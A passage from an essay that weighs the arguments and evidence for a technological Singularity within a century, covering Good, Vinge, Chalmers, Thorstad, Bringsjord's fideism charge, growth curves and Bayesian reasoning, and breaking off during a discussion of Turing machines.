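# The evidence for a technological Singularity within a century

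## What the claim says and what could count as evidence

The technological Singularity is a predicted event in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and then grows at an accelerating rate, transforming human history. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, and many of its supporters have expected the event within decades. No such event has happened, so supporters have no earlier cases to cite. They rely instead on arguments about what intelligent machines could do, trends in computing, measurements of current AI systems, and the judgment of people who build them. The question is how far these support the prediction that the Singularity will come within about a century.

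People who know the subject well disagree. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". The day before that report, the futurist Ramez Naam published a sceptic's case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarised it as arguing that no such explosion is imminent.

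Philosophers also disagree. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took the argument seriously and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half. (Human-level AI can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it.) Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, was willing to grant human-level AI for the sake of argument and still held that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Other critics regard belief in the Singularity as a kind of faith. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because people use the word "Singularity" for several different claims.

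### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

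Chalmers explains why the process should repeat. If people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and so better at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

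Each machine in that sequence could surpass the one before by a smaller and smaller amount. On some imagined scale, their intelligence could be 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2. The reasoning also doesn't establish how long each generation takes. An explosion requires the further assumptions that gains stay large and arrive quickly.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would bring about "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought such intelligence could come from computers, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technological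 progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. To Good's mechanism, Vinge added the claim that people cannot foresee what minds much better than theirs will do.

Writers often use "Singularity" more loosely, and some apply it to any very rapid technological change. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, for instance, asked whether a single week of AI results in November 2026, in fields from mathematics to art history, might be the beginning of the Singularity. Such results are evidence about what machines can do, but a list of them can't settle whether machine intelligence is now driving its own growth.

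Others use "singularity" to mean faster economic growth. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that measures of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, and that most people would call it a singularity if growth rates rose much above today's. They might, but an economy could speed up a great deal without any machine passing human intelligence.

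In the literal sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence, and Chalmers accepted that physical law imposes limits. Neither Good's argument nor Vinge's definition requires an infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that people now commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even one whose equations contain no infinity.

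The more careful versions of the claim have the same form. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that all accounts share two notions, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. Building on this, Thorstad divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that this growth will lead to a break in history.

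Whether acceleration supports the claim depends on which quantity is accelerating. Eden and colleagues list authors who measure acceleration in calculations per second per dollar, in economic output, and in the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given mass. Good's version concerns intelligence, which is much harder to measure. Eden and colleagues point out that IQ tests may become meaningless as a measure of superintelligent minds. A steep rise in calculations per dollar needs a further argument before it counts as evidence about intelligence.

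### Four steps

The claim that a Singularity will occur within a century combines four claims:

1. Machines reach human level.
2. Machines pass human level.
3. The self-improvement of machines accelerates by its own force, each gain in ability helping to produce the next one sooner.
4. All of this happens within about a century.

Chalmers makes a similar division. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step up the scale is a separate premise in his argument. His dates for the premises are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries, so one can accept his whole argument and still reject the claim about a single century.

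Evidence for one step of the argument is often not evidence for the next. A machine that matches people at every task anyone sets it might have learned to do so from human work, and would then need other sources of improvement to go further. Machines that surpass the best human researchers will make discoveries faster than people would, but discoveries may also get harder to make, and if the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress will be steady or slow down. Thorstad's objection is to this last step, from better researchers to accelerating progress, so granting that machines may reach human level does not answer it.

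Self-improvement can also begin before machines surpass people. AI systems that are worse than a good researcher overall can still write code or prepare training data for their successors, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already prepare such data. So the third claim has some early evidence of its own, though this evidence doesn't show that the loop will keep accelerating.

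The four steps together are also less likely than any one of them. For example, someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 percent. The same arithmetic applies to other figures, and it is easy to forget when the word "Singularity" covers all four claims.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can describe different curves. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

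The simplest hyperbolic equation is N = C / (T − t), where t is the present date, T is a fixed later date and C is a constant. N doubles whenever the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit in before T. The equation has no finite value at T, which is called a mathematical singularity.

The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

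| Year | Linear: adds 0.1 a year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: 20 / (20 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | no finite value |

The three stay within 0.2 of one another for the first ten years. An observer in year 10 with rough measurements could hardly tell them apart, even though one reaches infinity in year 20.

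A well-known real case is the hyperbolic curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026, von Foerster's birthday, with an error of five and a half years either way, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the curve's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each is close to half the time then remaining, as the equation requires. Actual population followed the curve until the 1990s and then fell below it. The infinity was a property of the equation, not a forecast. Von Foerster expected population to depart from the curve, according to Rocha (2026) in *Prediction misses the point of von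 Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, and had suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would intervene.

For a claim about a single century, the rate of growth matters as much as the shape of the curve. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, but only twenty years if it doubled every two years. Growth is exponential in both cases, but a thousandfold rise within a century requires a doubling at least every ten years, or about 7 percent growth a year. Thorstad compares these with a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

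When something grows exponentially, the amount added each year rises but the percentage growth stays the same, so whether the growth is accelerating depends on which of these one measures. A steady exponential has no special date at which it takes off, so anyone who uses one to predict a break in history has to explain what changes when the quantity reaches a particular level. The usual answer is that machines surpass human intelligence.

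Growth must also last. Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before any singularity, so growth follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. They write that nobody knows at what point those frictions will begin to matter for the automation of AI research.

### Kinds of evidence

Eden and colleagues asked the contributors to their volume whether and how the hypothesis could be refuted or corroborated. Vinge had already given one answer. Without a Singularity, he said, hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever "wake up". A claim about the future can have five kinds of support before the century ends.

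**Observation of instances** is the most direct kind of evidence. Researchers can watch machines do intellectual work and compare the results with what people produce, often using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Observation works well for the claims about reaching and passing human level, at least on the benchmark's tasks. It is less useful for the claim about sustained self-improvement, because researchers can so far observe only the early stages of the automation of AI research.

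**Deductive proof** would settle the matter if anyone had premises that nobody could reasonably doubt. Chalmers's argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. The uncertainty is therefore all in the premises, which need some other kind of evidence. Supporters rarely claim certainty. On the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog, the sociologist Ted Goertzel reviewed the 2012 volume and complained that sceptics went to great pains to refute a claim of mathematical certainty that none of its authors had made.

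**Extrapolation** extends a measured pattern beyond the range of the data. The best-known pattern is Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Writers often use the name more loosely, for growth in computer speed or in the amount of calculation a dollar buys. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI methods threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute.

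Such a trend points to a Singularity only if it continues and more compute brings more ability. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute might yield exponential growth in ability, only linear growth, or something in between.

**A causal model with measured parameters** goes further than extrapolating a trend because it includes the process that produces the trend. Von Foerster's population curve did not include births or deaths. A demographer who models both can see birth rates falling and expect growth to slow, even while the total is still rising. A similar model for AI would need to measure at least how much a better AI system speeds up AI research and how much harder each further improvement becomes. Those measurements would give a reason to expect acceleration or a slowdown, but they would come from present conditions, and either value might change once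 machines do most of the research.

**Expert testimony** is indirect evidence, and its value depends on what the experts know and how accurate similar forecasts have been. It can also lead to double counting. Vinge based his prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on the trend in computer hardware, so citing both the trend and his prediction mostly counts the same evidence twice.

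How much evidence is enough depends on how probable the claim seems beforehand. Thorstad regards sustained growth of this kind as so unusual that the claim starts with a low probability, and he asks its supporters for many excellent reasons to believe it. On his view, it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out. A reader who already finds Good's mechanism plausible will ask for less evidence, so the two may draw different conclusions from the same measurements.

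## The argument that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argued that belief in the Singularity fails the standard of evidence they set for predictions of this kind. They concluded that believers are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith, without support from reason or observation. They wrote that this finding "in no way implies" that the prediction is false, just as they would not call a friend's religious belief false merely because the friend had no evidence for it.

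### The standard

The paper defines the Singularity as the arrival on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than people. It examines the proposition, labelled S, that this will happen in the near future, meaning "any length of time short of a century". Counted from 2012, that deadline falls in 2112. The paper treats this as generous, since Good had expected the event by 2000, Vinge between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021 and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2030. It treats Chalmers's "within centuries" as too loose to test.

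S does not require acceleration or self-improvement. It would be true if ordinary research produced vastly superhuman machines by slow, steady steps, without an intelligence explosion. Supporters bring in self-improvement only in their argument for S.

Bringsjord and colleagues place S in a class of propositions about events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if learning of it would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behaviour significantly. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet observe, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their main examples are the miracles in the Christian creeds, such as the Resurrection. They note that a tiny departure from physical law in a remote corner of the universe would not count as a miracle, because it would not be weighty. They use miracles because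 philosophers have spent centuries asking what would justify belief in them, and they think the same standards should apply to beliefs about machines. They do not call the Singularity supernatural.

To grade evidence they borrow a nine-point scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The upper five grades are these, with examples based on theirs:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
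| Evident | There is a cup in front of me, for a healthy person looking at one |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A defendant's guilt, on evidence strong enough for a murder conviction |
| Probable | A defendant's guilt, on evidence that favours it but is too weak to convict |
| Counterbalanced | A claim on which a rational person would not bet either way |

Four more grades run down from there to "certainly false". With this scale the authors define three views about when one should believe a weighty, unseen and temporally removed proposition:

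- Rationalism requires a deductive argument in which every inference is valid and every premise is at least probable. Strong rationalism asks for premises that are certain, which amounts to a proof. Moderate rationalism asks for evident premises, and weak rationalism for probable ones.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or being, perhaps followed by a deduction from what someone perceived.
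- Fideism holds that one ought to believe the proposition despite having little or no evidence. Every argument for it has at least one claim that is counterbalanced or worse.

The authors favour strong rationalism. They also hold that an argument is only as strong as its weakest inference or premise, so one counterbalanced premise is enough to make a believer a fideist. They call this kind of fideist "timid", whereas the bravest fideists believe contradictions.

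### Applying it to Good's argument

Bringsjord and colleagues test what they regard as the main serious argument for the Singularity, Good's argument as restated by Chalmers. Its premises are that people will create human-level AI, that human-level AI will create AI more intelligent than any person, and that this AI will create superintelligence. The argument is valid, so its strength depends on how well supported its premises are.

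"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" denies that the premises are certain or beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might do something that no ordinary computer can. It also denies that the first premise is evident, because no observation available in 2012 made it so. At that time, a sharp toddler used language better than any machine, and no machine could take the mathematical description of an arbitrary function on whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even when the function was as simple as those in introductory programming classes. Machines have since passed both tests, so these observations no longer count against the first premise.

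That leaves weak rationalism. The authors traced AI back more than two thousand years to Aristotle's systems of reasoning, and said that in 2012 computers with very fast hardware still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They therefore judged human-level AI highly unlikely, but conceded that this "isn't much of an argument".

The authors also offer a more principled argument. Supporters say they know that machines more intelligent than people will probably arrive. To know this, they must know what the difference in intelligence consists of, but the authors found no account of it in supporters' writings. The authors argue that greater speed would not be enough. Programmers already know a method for playing perfect chess, which is in effect to check every possible continuation, and the authors would not consider visiting aliens ultraintelligent just because their hardware was fast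 enough to run it. They would not consider a system ultraintelligent for steering every vehicle on the planet in real time either. They want supporters to name the functions that a superintelligent machine could compute and a person could not.

This demand is too strong. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster can tell that the grandmaster plays better without a theory of what makes the difference. Similarly, people could tell from a machine's results that it outdid the best researchers. The demand has more force against the third premise, because no existing scale of intelligence extends to the kind of machine that premise describes, and it is hard even to say what would count as evidence for one.

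### Whether "fideist" is the right word

The argument is that believers are not rationalists or empiricists and so must be fideists. But under the definition used in the argument, fideism is a view about what one *ought* to believe without evidence. Someone who mistakenly thinks the evidence for the Singularity is good does not hold this view. Such a person has misjudged the evidence, and this mistake calls for correction by ordinary argument.

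Philosophers of religion usually mean something narrower by "fideism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* cites Alvin Plantinga's definition, on which a fideist relies on faith alone and disparages reason in the search for truth. A few Protestant theologians have applied the word to themselves, but most writers have used it as a criticism, and *Fideism* calls it problematic as a description for that reason. Good and Chalmers don't fit Plantinga's definition, because they gave arguments and invited people to find fault with them.

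Bringsjord and Bringsjord also changed their definition of fideism between drafts. In an earlier abstract with the same title, they reserved the term for belief with no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. They concluded that belief in the Singularity was "not to be taken seriously" unless one welcomed it as a religious view of the lowest order. The published definition is broad enough to include a person who has a reasonable argument with one doubtful premise.

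The standard is also too lenient in one respect. If each of the three premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the argument satisfies weak rationalism. Yet the chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent, so a rational person would bet against the conclusion. The weakest-link rule doesn't account for this because it uses only the lowest grade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, Chisholm explained justification in terms of which beliefs are preferable to others, and such a ranking has no numbers to multiply. The rule also applies to only one argument at a time, but several independent weak arguments can together make a strong case.

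The scheme also does not cover people who merely think the Singularity has a fair chance of happening. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance, and supports some precautions for that reason, does not believe S. Bringsjord and colleagues set aside a related case, Pascal's Wager, in which the possibility of an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however small the chance. Critics object that the same reasoning would support betting on any number of rival gods. Precautions against a dangerous technology can be justified without an infinite reward, but the probability used to justify them still needs some basis.

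The word "faith" fits some related beliefs better. In *Software Immortals*, a neighbouring chapter of the 2012 collection, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the hope that machines after the Singularity will let people live on as software. Kurzweil conceded that a software copy made while he was alive would not be him. That counts against patternism, the theory that a person is a pattern that could be moved to a computer, but he kept it as his "personal philosophy". Proudfoot classed this as belief despite perceived falsehood, one traditional description of faith. She also suggested that such hopes relieve the fear of death, but added that this does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis. Bringsjord and colleagues left software immortality out of S, so objections to it don't apply to their proposition.

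### Vinge's reply

In a reply in the collection, Vinge agreed that pure rationalism is useless for discussing the Singularity, but only because he thought it "not much use outside of mathematics". He thought scientists do better to combine reasoning with observations and experiments that can quickly disprove as much as possible, though he admitted that people can rarely do this for future progress in science and engineering. Planners therefore consider several scenarios, then watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that show which one is unfolding. Vinge accepted that some of the people involved may act on faith, and he saw no harm in that, because without it there would be fewer failed ventures but also fewer innovations.

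Vinge also answered the complaint that nobody had said what superhuman intelligence is. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that passes the Turing test and is then run much faster. In that test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Vinge expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more, but thought weak superhumanity gave a goal as specific as Turing's. He suspected that the computers of 2012 could already do the programming test about as well as people.

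Vinge is right that we shouldn't ask for proof. He is less fair to weak rationalism, which accepts probable premises and so leaves room for the observations he recommends. His scenarios can also justify preparing for a Singularity, but they don't justify believing that one will come. A planner can reasonably prepare for a flood that has a 5 percent chance of happening, but having a scenario for the flood is no reason to expect it.

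Milestones can test the prediction better if people choose them in advance and accept that missing them would count against it. Vinge complained that critics call a milestone trivial once a machine has passed it. The programming test avoids this problem because sceptics proposed it themselves when they thought machines could not pass it. But it tested the first premise. A machine's ability to write programs as well as a student is some evidence about human-level ability, but little evidence about whether its successors will improve at an accelerating rate.

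### An eclipse and a chain reaction

Other unseen events show what the standard allows. Astronomers predict a total solar eclipse on September 14, 2099. Photo Ephemeris' *Total Solar Eclipse* puts its maximum at 16:57:53 Universal Time over the North Atlantic, with 5 minutes 18 seconds of totality on a path 241 kilometres wide. Nobody has seen this eclipse, so belief in it fails the empiricist test, as belief in any future event must. It passes weak rationalism easily. (An eclipse isn't weighty in the authors' sense, but the same kind of calculation would support predicting an asteroid impact, which is.)

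Astronomers predict the 2099 eclipse from tables of the positions of the Sun and Moon, which Popular Science describes as still the key to the method. They find the times when the two cross paths, project the Moon's shadow onto the Earth, and work out which part of the Earth will be facing it. The tables rest on laws of motion that observers have tested for centuries. Astronomers can also check earlier cases, because eclipses recur in families whose members come about 18 years apart. Fred Espenak's *21st Century Catalog of Solar Eclipses* puts the 2099 eclipse in the same family as the one of July 2009, which people watched, and those of August 2027 and August 2045.

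Even this prediction involves extrapolation, because the Earth's rotation is irregular. NASA's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* advises estimating the rotation's future effect on clock time by extending recent values, with uncertainty that grows further into the future. Espenak lists an uncertainty of about 18 seconds by 2092. The astronomer Jean Meeus, in *Delta T*, calculates that an error of 240 seconds would move an eclipse's path by one degree of longitude, so 18 seconds would move the 2099 path by roughly 8 kilometres. Newer data have already moved the predicted point of greatest eclipse in 2045 by almost 5 miles and its times by about 20 seconds, according to the Science Museum of Virginia's *The Early Bird Catches the Eclipse*. The extrapolation affects where and when people will see the eclipse, but not whether it will happen.

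In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at each step, and this chain reaction would release enormous energy. He applied for a patent in 1934. The mechanism was sound, but he knew of no element that behaved this way, and his early candidates, beryllium and indium, did not work. By the 2012 standard, his argument had a premise that was counterbalanced at best, so a firm belief that a chain reaction was coming would have made him a fideist, even though the belief would have been correct.

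The evidence then came in stages. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and that the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if one may die of it. Within months, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each split released more than one neutron on average.

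It was still unclear whether enough neutrons would survive to split further nuclei. Physicists expressed this as a number, k, the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Fermi's first large test pile of uranium and graphite, in 1941, had a k of about 0.87, at which 1,000 neutrons fall to about 250 in ten generations. Purer materials and a better design raised k. On December 2, 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team reached about 1.0006, and the reaction sustained itself.

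The Singularity resembles the chain reaction much more than the eclipse. Good described a process in which each generation produces the next, but he didn't know how to build a machine that could start it. Szilard was in roughly the same position in 1933. No one can derive a Singularity's date from tested laws, and no one has observed an earlier one. People also have to extrapolate to predict whether a Singularity will happen at all, whereas for the eclipse they extrapolate only the details.

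The comparison should not reassure supporters too much. People remember Szilard's idea because it worked, and a fair sample would include the many plausible mechanisms that failed. A chain reaction was also easier to forecast, because the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases does not fall as the pile gets bigger. For AI, the quantity that corresponds to k is how much further improvement each round of improvement makes possible, and this may well shrink as the easier discoveries run out.

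### Extraordinary claims and prior probability

Thorstad asks for strong evidence for reasons unrelated to faith. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he counts a claim as extraordinary if it is unlikely before one considers the evidence in question. He applies this principle to claims of accelerating growth, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues mostly doubted human-level AI. Later progress has weakened their case much more than his.

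Bayes's rule makes the principle exact. It works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and someone finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds become 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17 percent.

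Counting cases gives the same result. If 100 of 10,000 claims are true, and evidence of this sort turns up for 80 percent of the true claims and 4 percent of the false ones, then it turns up for 80 true claims and 396 false ones. Only about 17 percent of the 476 claims with such evidence are true, even though the evidence is good, because there were so many more false claims to begin with.

The next table shows the effect of the same evidence on other starting points, and then the effect of adding a second, independent piece of equal strength. Together, the two pieces multiply the odds by 400.

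| Prior probability | After one piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 30% | 90% | 99% |

Two people can therefore agree about the strength of a piece of evidence and still end up at 17 percent and 90 percent, because one began at 1 percent and the other at 30. Sometimes the person who begins higher has a weaker claim in mind, such as that machines will merely surpass people. The prior also depends on what a person already accepts. Someone who accepts that human-level AI will exist should ask how likely an intelligence explosion is given that AI, and this probability is at least as high as the probability that both occur.

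The right-hand column assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the second repeats the first, a claim that started at 1 percent and rose to 17 percent after the first piece stays at 17 percent. If, given the first piece, the second is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 40 instead of 400, and the probability reaches only 29 percent. The forecasts by Kurzweil and Vinge overlap in this way, since both relied on growing computer power.

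Supporters and sceptics can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. One would expect rapid progress in AI both before an intelligence explosion and in the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. If both would look much the same up to now, the ratio is close to 1, and even a very impressive record of progress will hardly change anyone's opinion about the explosion. Telling the two apart requires evidence about something on which they differ, such as whether each improvement in AI is making the next one come sooner.

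## Attempts to prove or disprove it by argument alone

A proof that a Singularity must happen, or that it cannot, would settle the question in advance. Chalmers has given the most careful argument that it will happen, and several critics hold that mathematics rules it out.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers argues as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any person soon after.
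3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be AI far beyond people soon after.

It follows that there will be AI far beyond people "before too long".

Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. Lacking the ability doesn't count, because the conclusion would then be only that a Singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Even so, one can accept the whole argument and expect no Singularity, because governments might stop the research. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles are people or machines choosing not to go on. When he discussed the idea at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not stop the work, since that would only make it more likely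 that a foreign power got there first.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. Such a simulation would be human-level AI. The philosopher John Searle has objected that it might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He admits that emulation could fail if some nonphysical process helps to run the brain, but he sees little evidence of one.

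Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it failed almost everywhere else, so their existence doesn't show that the task is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in one of 26 commentaries on the argument. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, but he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

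The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a good candidate, because once it has produced a human-level system, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction is not extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers's best argument for the first premise therefore gives little direct support to the second. He replied that emulated brains running on fast computers could help researchers find an extendible method. This limitation matters less now than it did in 2010, because today's leading AI systems come from machine learning.

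A critic could also say that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers considers this implausible, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit.

The argument is valid, but so is a parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, and Chalmers suggests two reasons why. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the brain's capacity probably limits how far the process can go. He thinks designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. Whether it does depends on facts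 about AI research that can't be determined from the form of the argument.

### Does each gain produce another as large?

Chalmers's third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as people.

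The result is very different if the gains shrink. The table shows the latest machine's intelligence as a multiple of the human level, assuming a first gain of 10 percent.

| Size of each later gain | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 2.59 | 117 | None |
| 90% of the previous gain | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Half the previous gain | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

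In the second row, the gains are 10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on. An observer might not notice the difference from steady gains over the first few generations, but the machines never reach three times the human level.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases in intelligence would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it beats its creator by at least a fixed amount. He is right about the definitions, but they don't guarantee that anyone will build machines that satisfy them, so he also needs the proportionality thesis.

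The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each doubling the previous score. If researchers report the logarithm to base 2 instead, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the gain from the second machine to the third is 100 percent and the next gain is only 50 percent. Chalmers acknowledges the problem and restricts his argument to scales that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. Those intuitions are probably not precise enough to tell a steady 10 percent gain from a shrinking one.

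His direct evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10 percent. He says that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad points out that the first of these claims restates the proportionality thesis, so Turing's example is the only support left for it. That example comes from one moment in the history of computing, but the thesis has to hold over many generations of machines. The moment also favours the thesis, because most of the easy discoveries were still to be made. Thorstad adds that using this example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, and suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent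 than he was but much less able to design a computer.

Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, as long as the other abilities people care about rise with it. Thorstad responds that Turing is then a poor example in another way, since it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

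Thorstad's objection leaves the thesis with very little support from the Turing example, but the thesis could still be true. Chalmers also needs less than his word "always" suggests, because the gains have to hold up for only one kind of machine, and only until that machine far surpasses people. He never claimed to have proved even this. In 2012 he wrote that his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. Researchers would have to measure what AI research yields to learn whether the gains hold up for 49 generations, or for five.

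Chalmers has a fallback argument that relies on speed. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if there were no better methods of thinking left to find. This argument doesn't need the proportionality thesis, but five years is about 158 million seconds, so it depends on hardware becoming enormously faster.

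### Machines of the same class

Most of the supposed disproofs begin with the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Turing proved that some tasks are beyond every such machine. The best known is the halting problem, which asks for a method of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Mathematicians have also defined more powerful machines that nobody knows how to build. An infinite-time Turing machine can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on, so it could solve the halting problem by running each program forever and then checking whether it had stopped.

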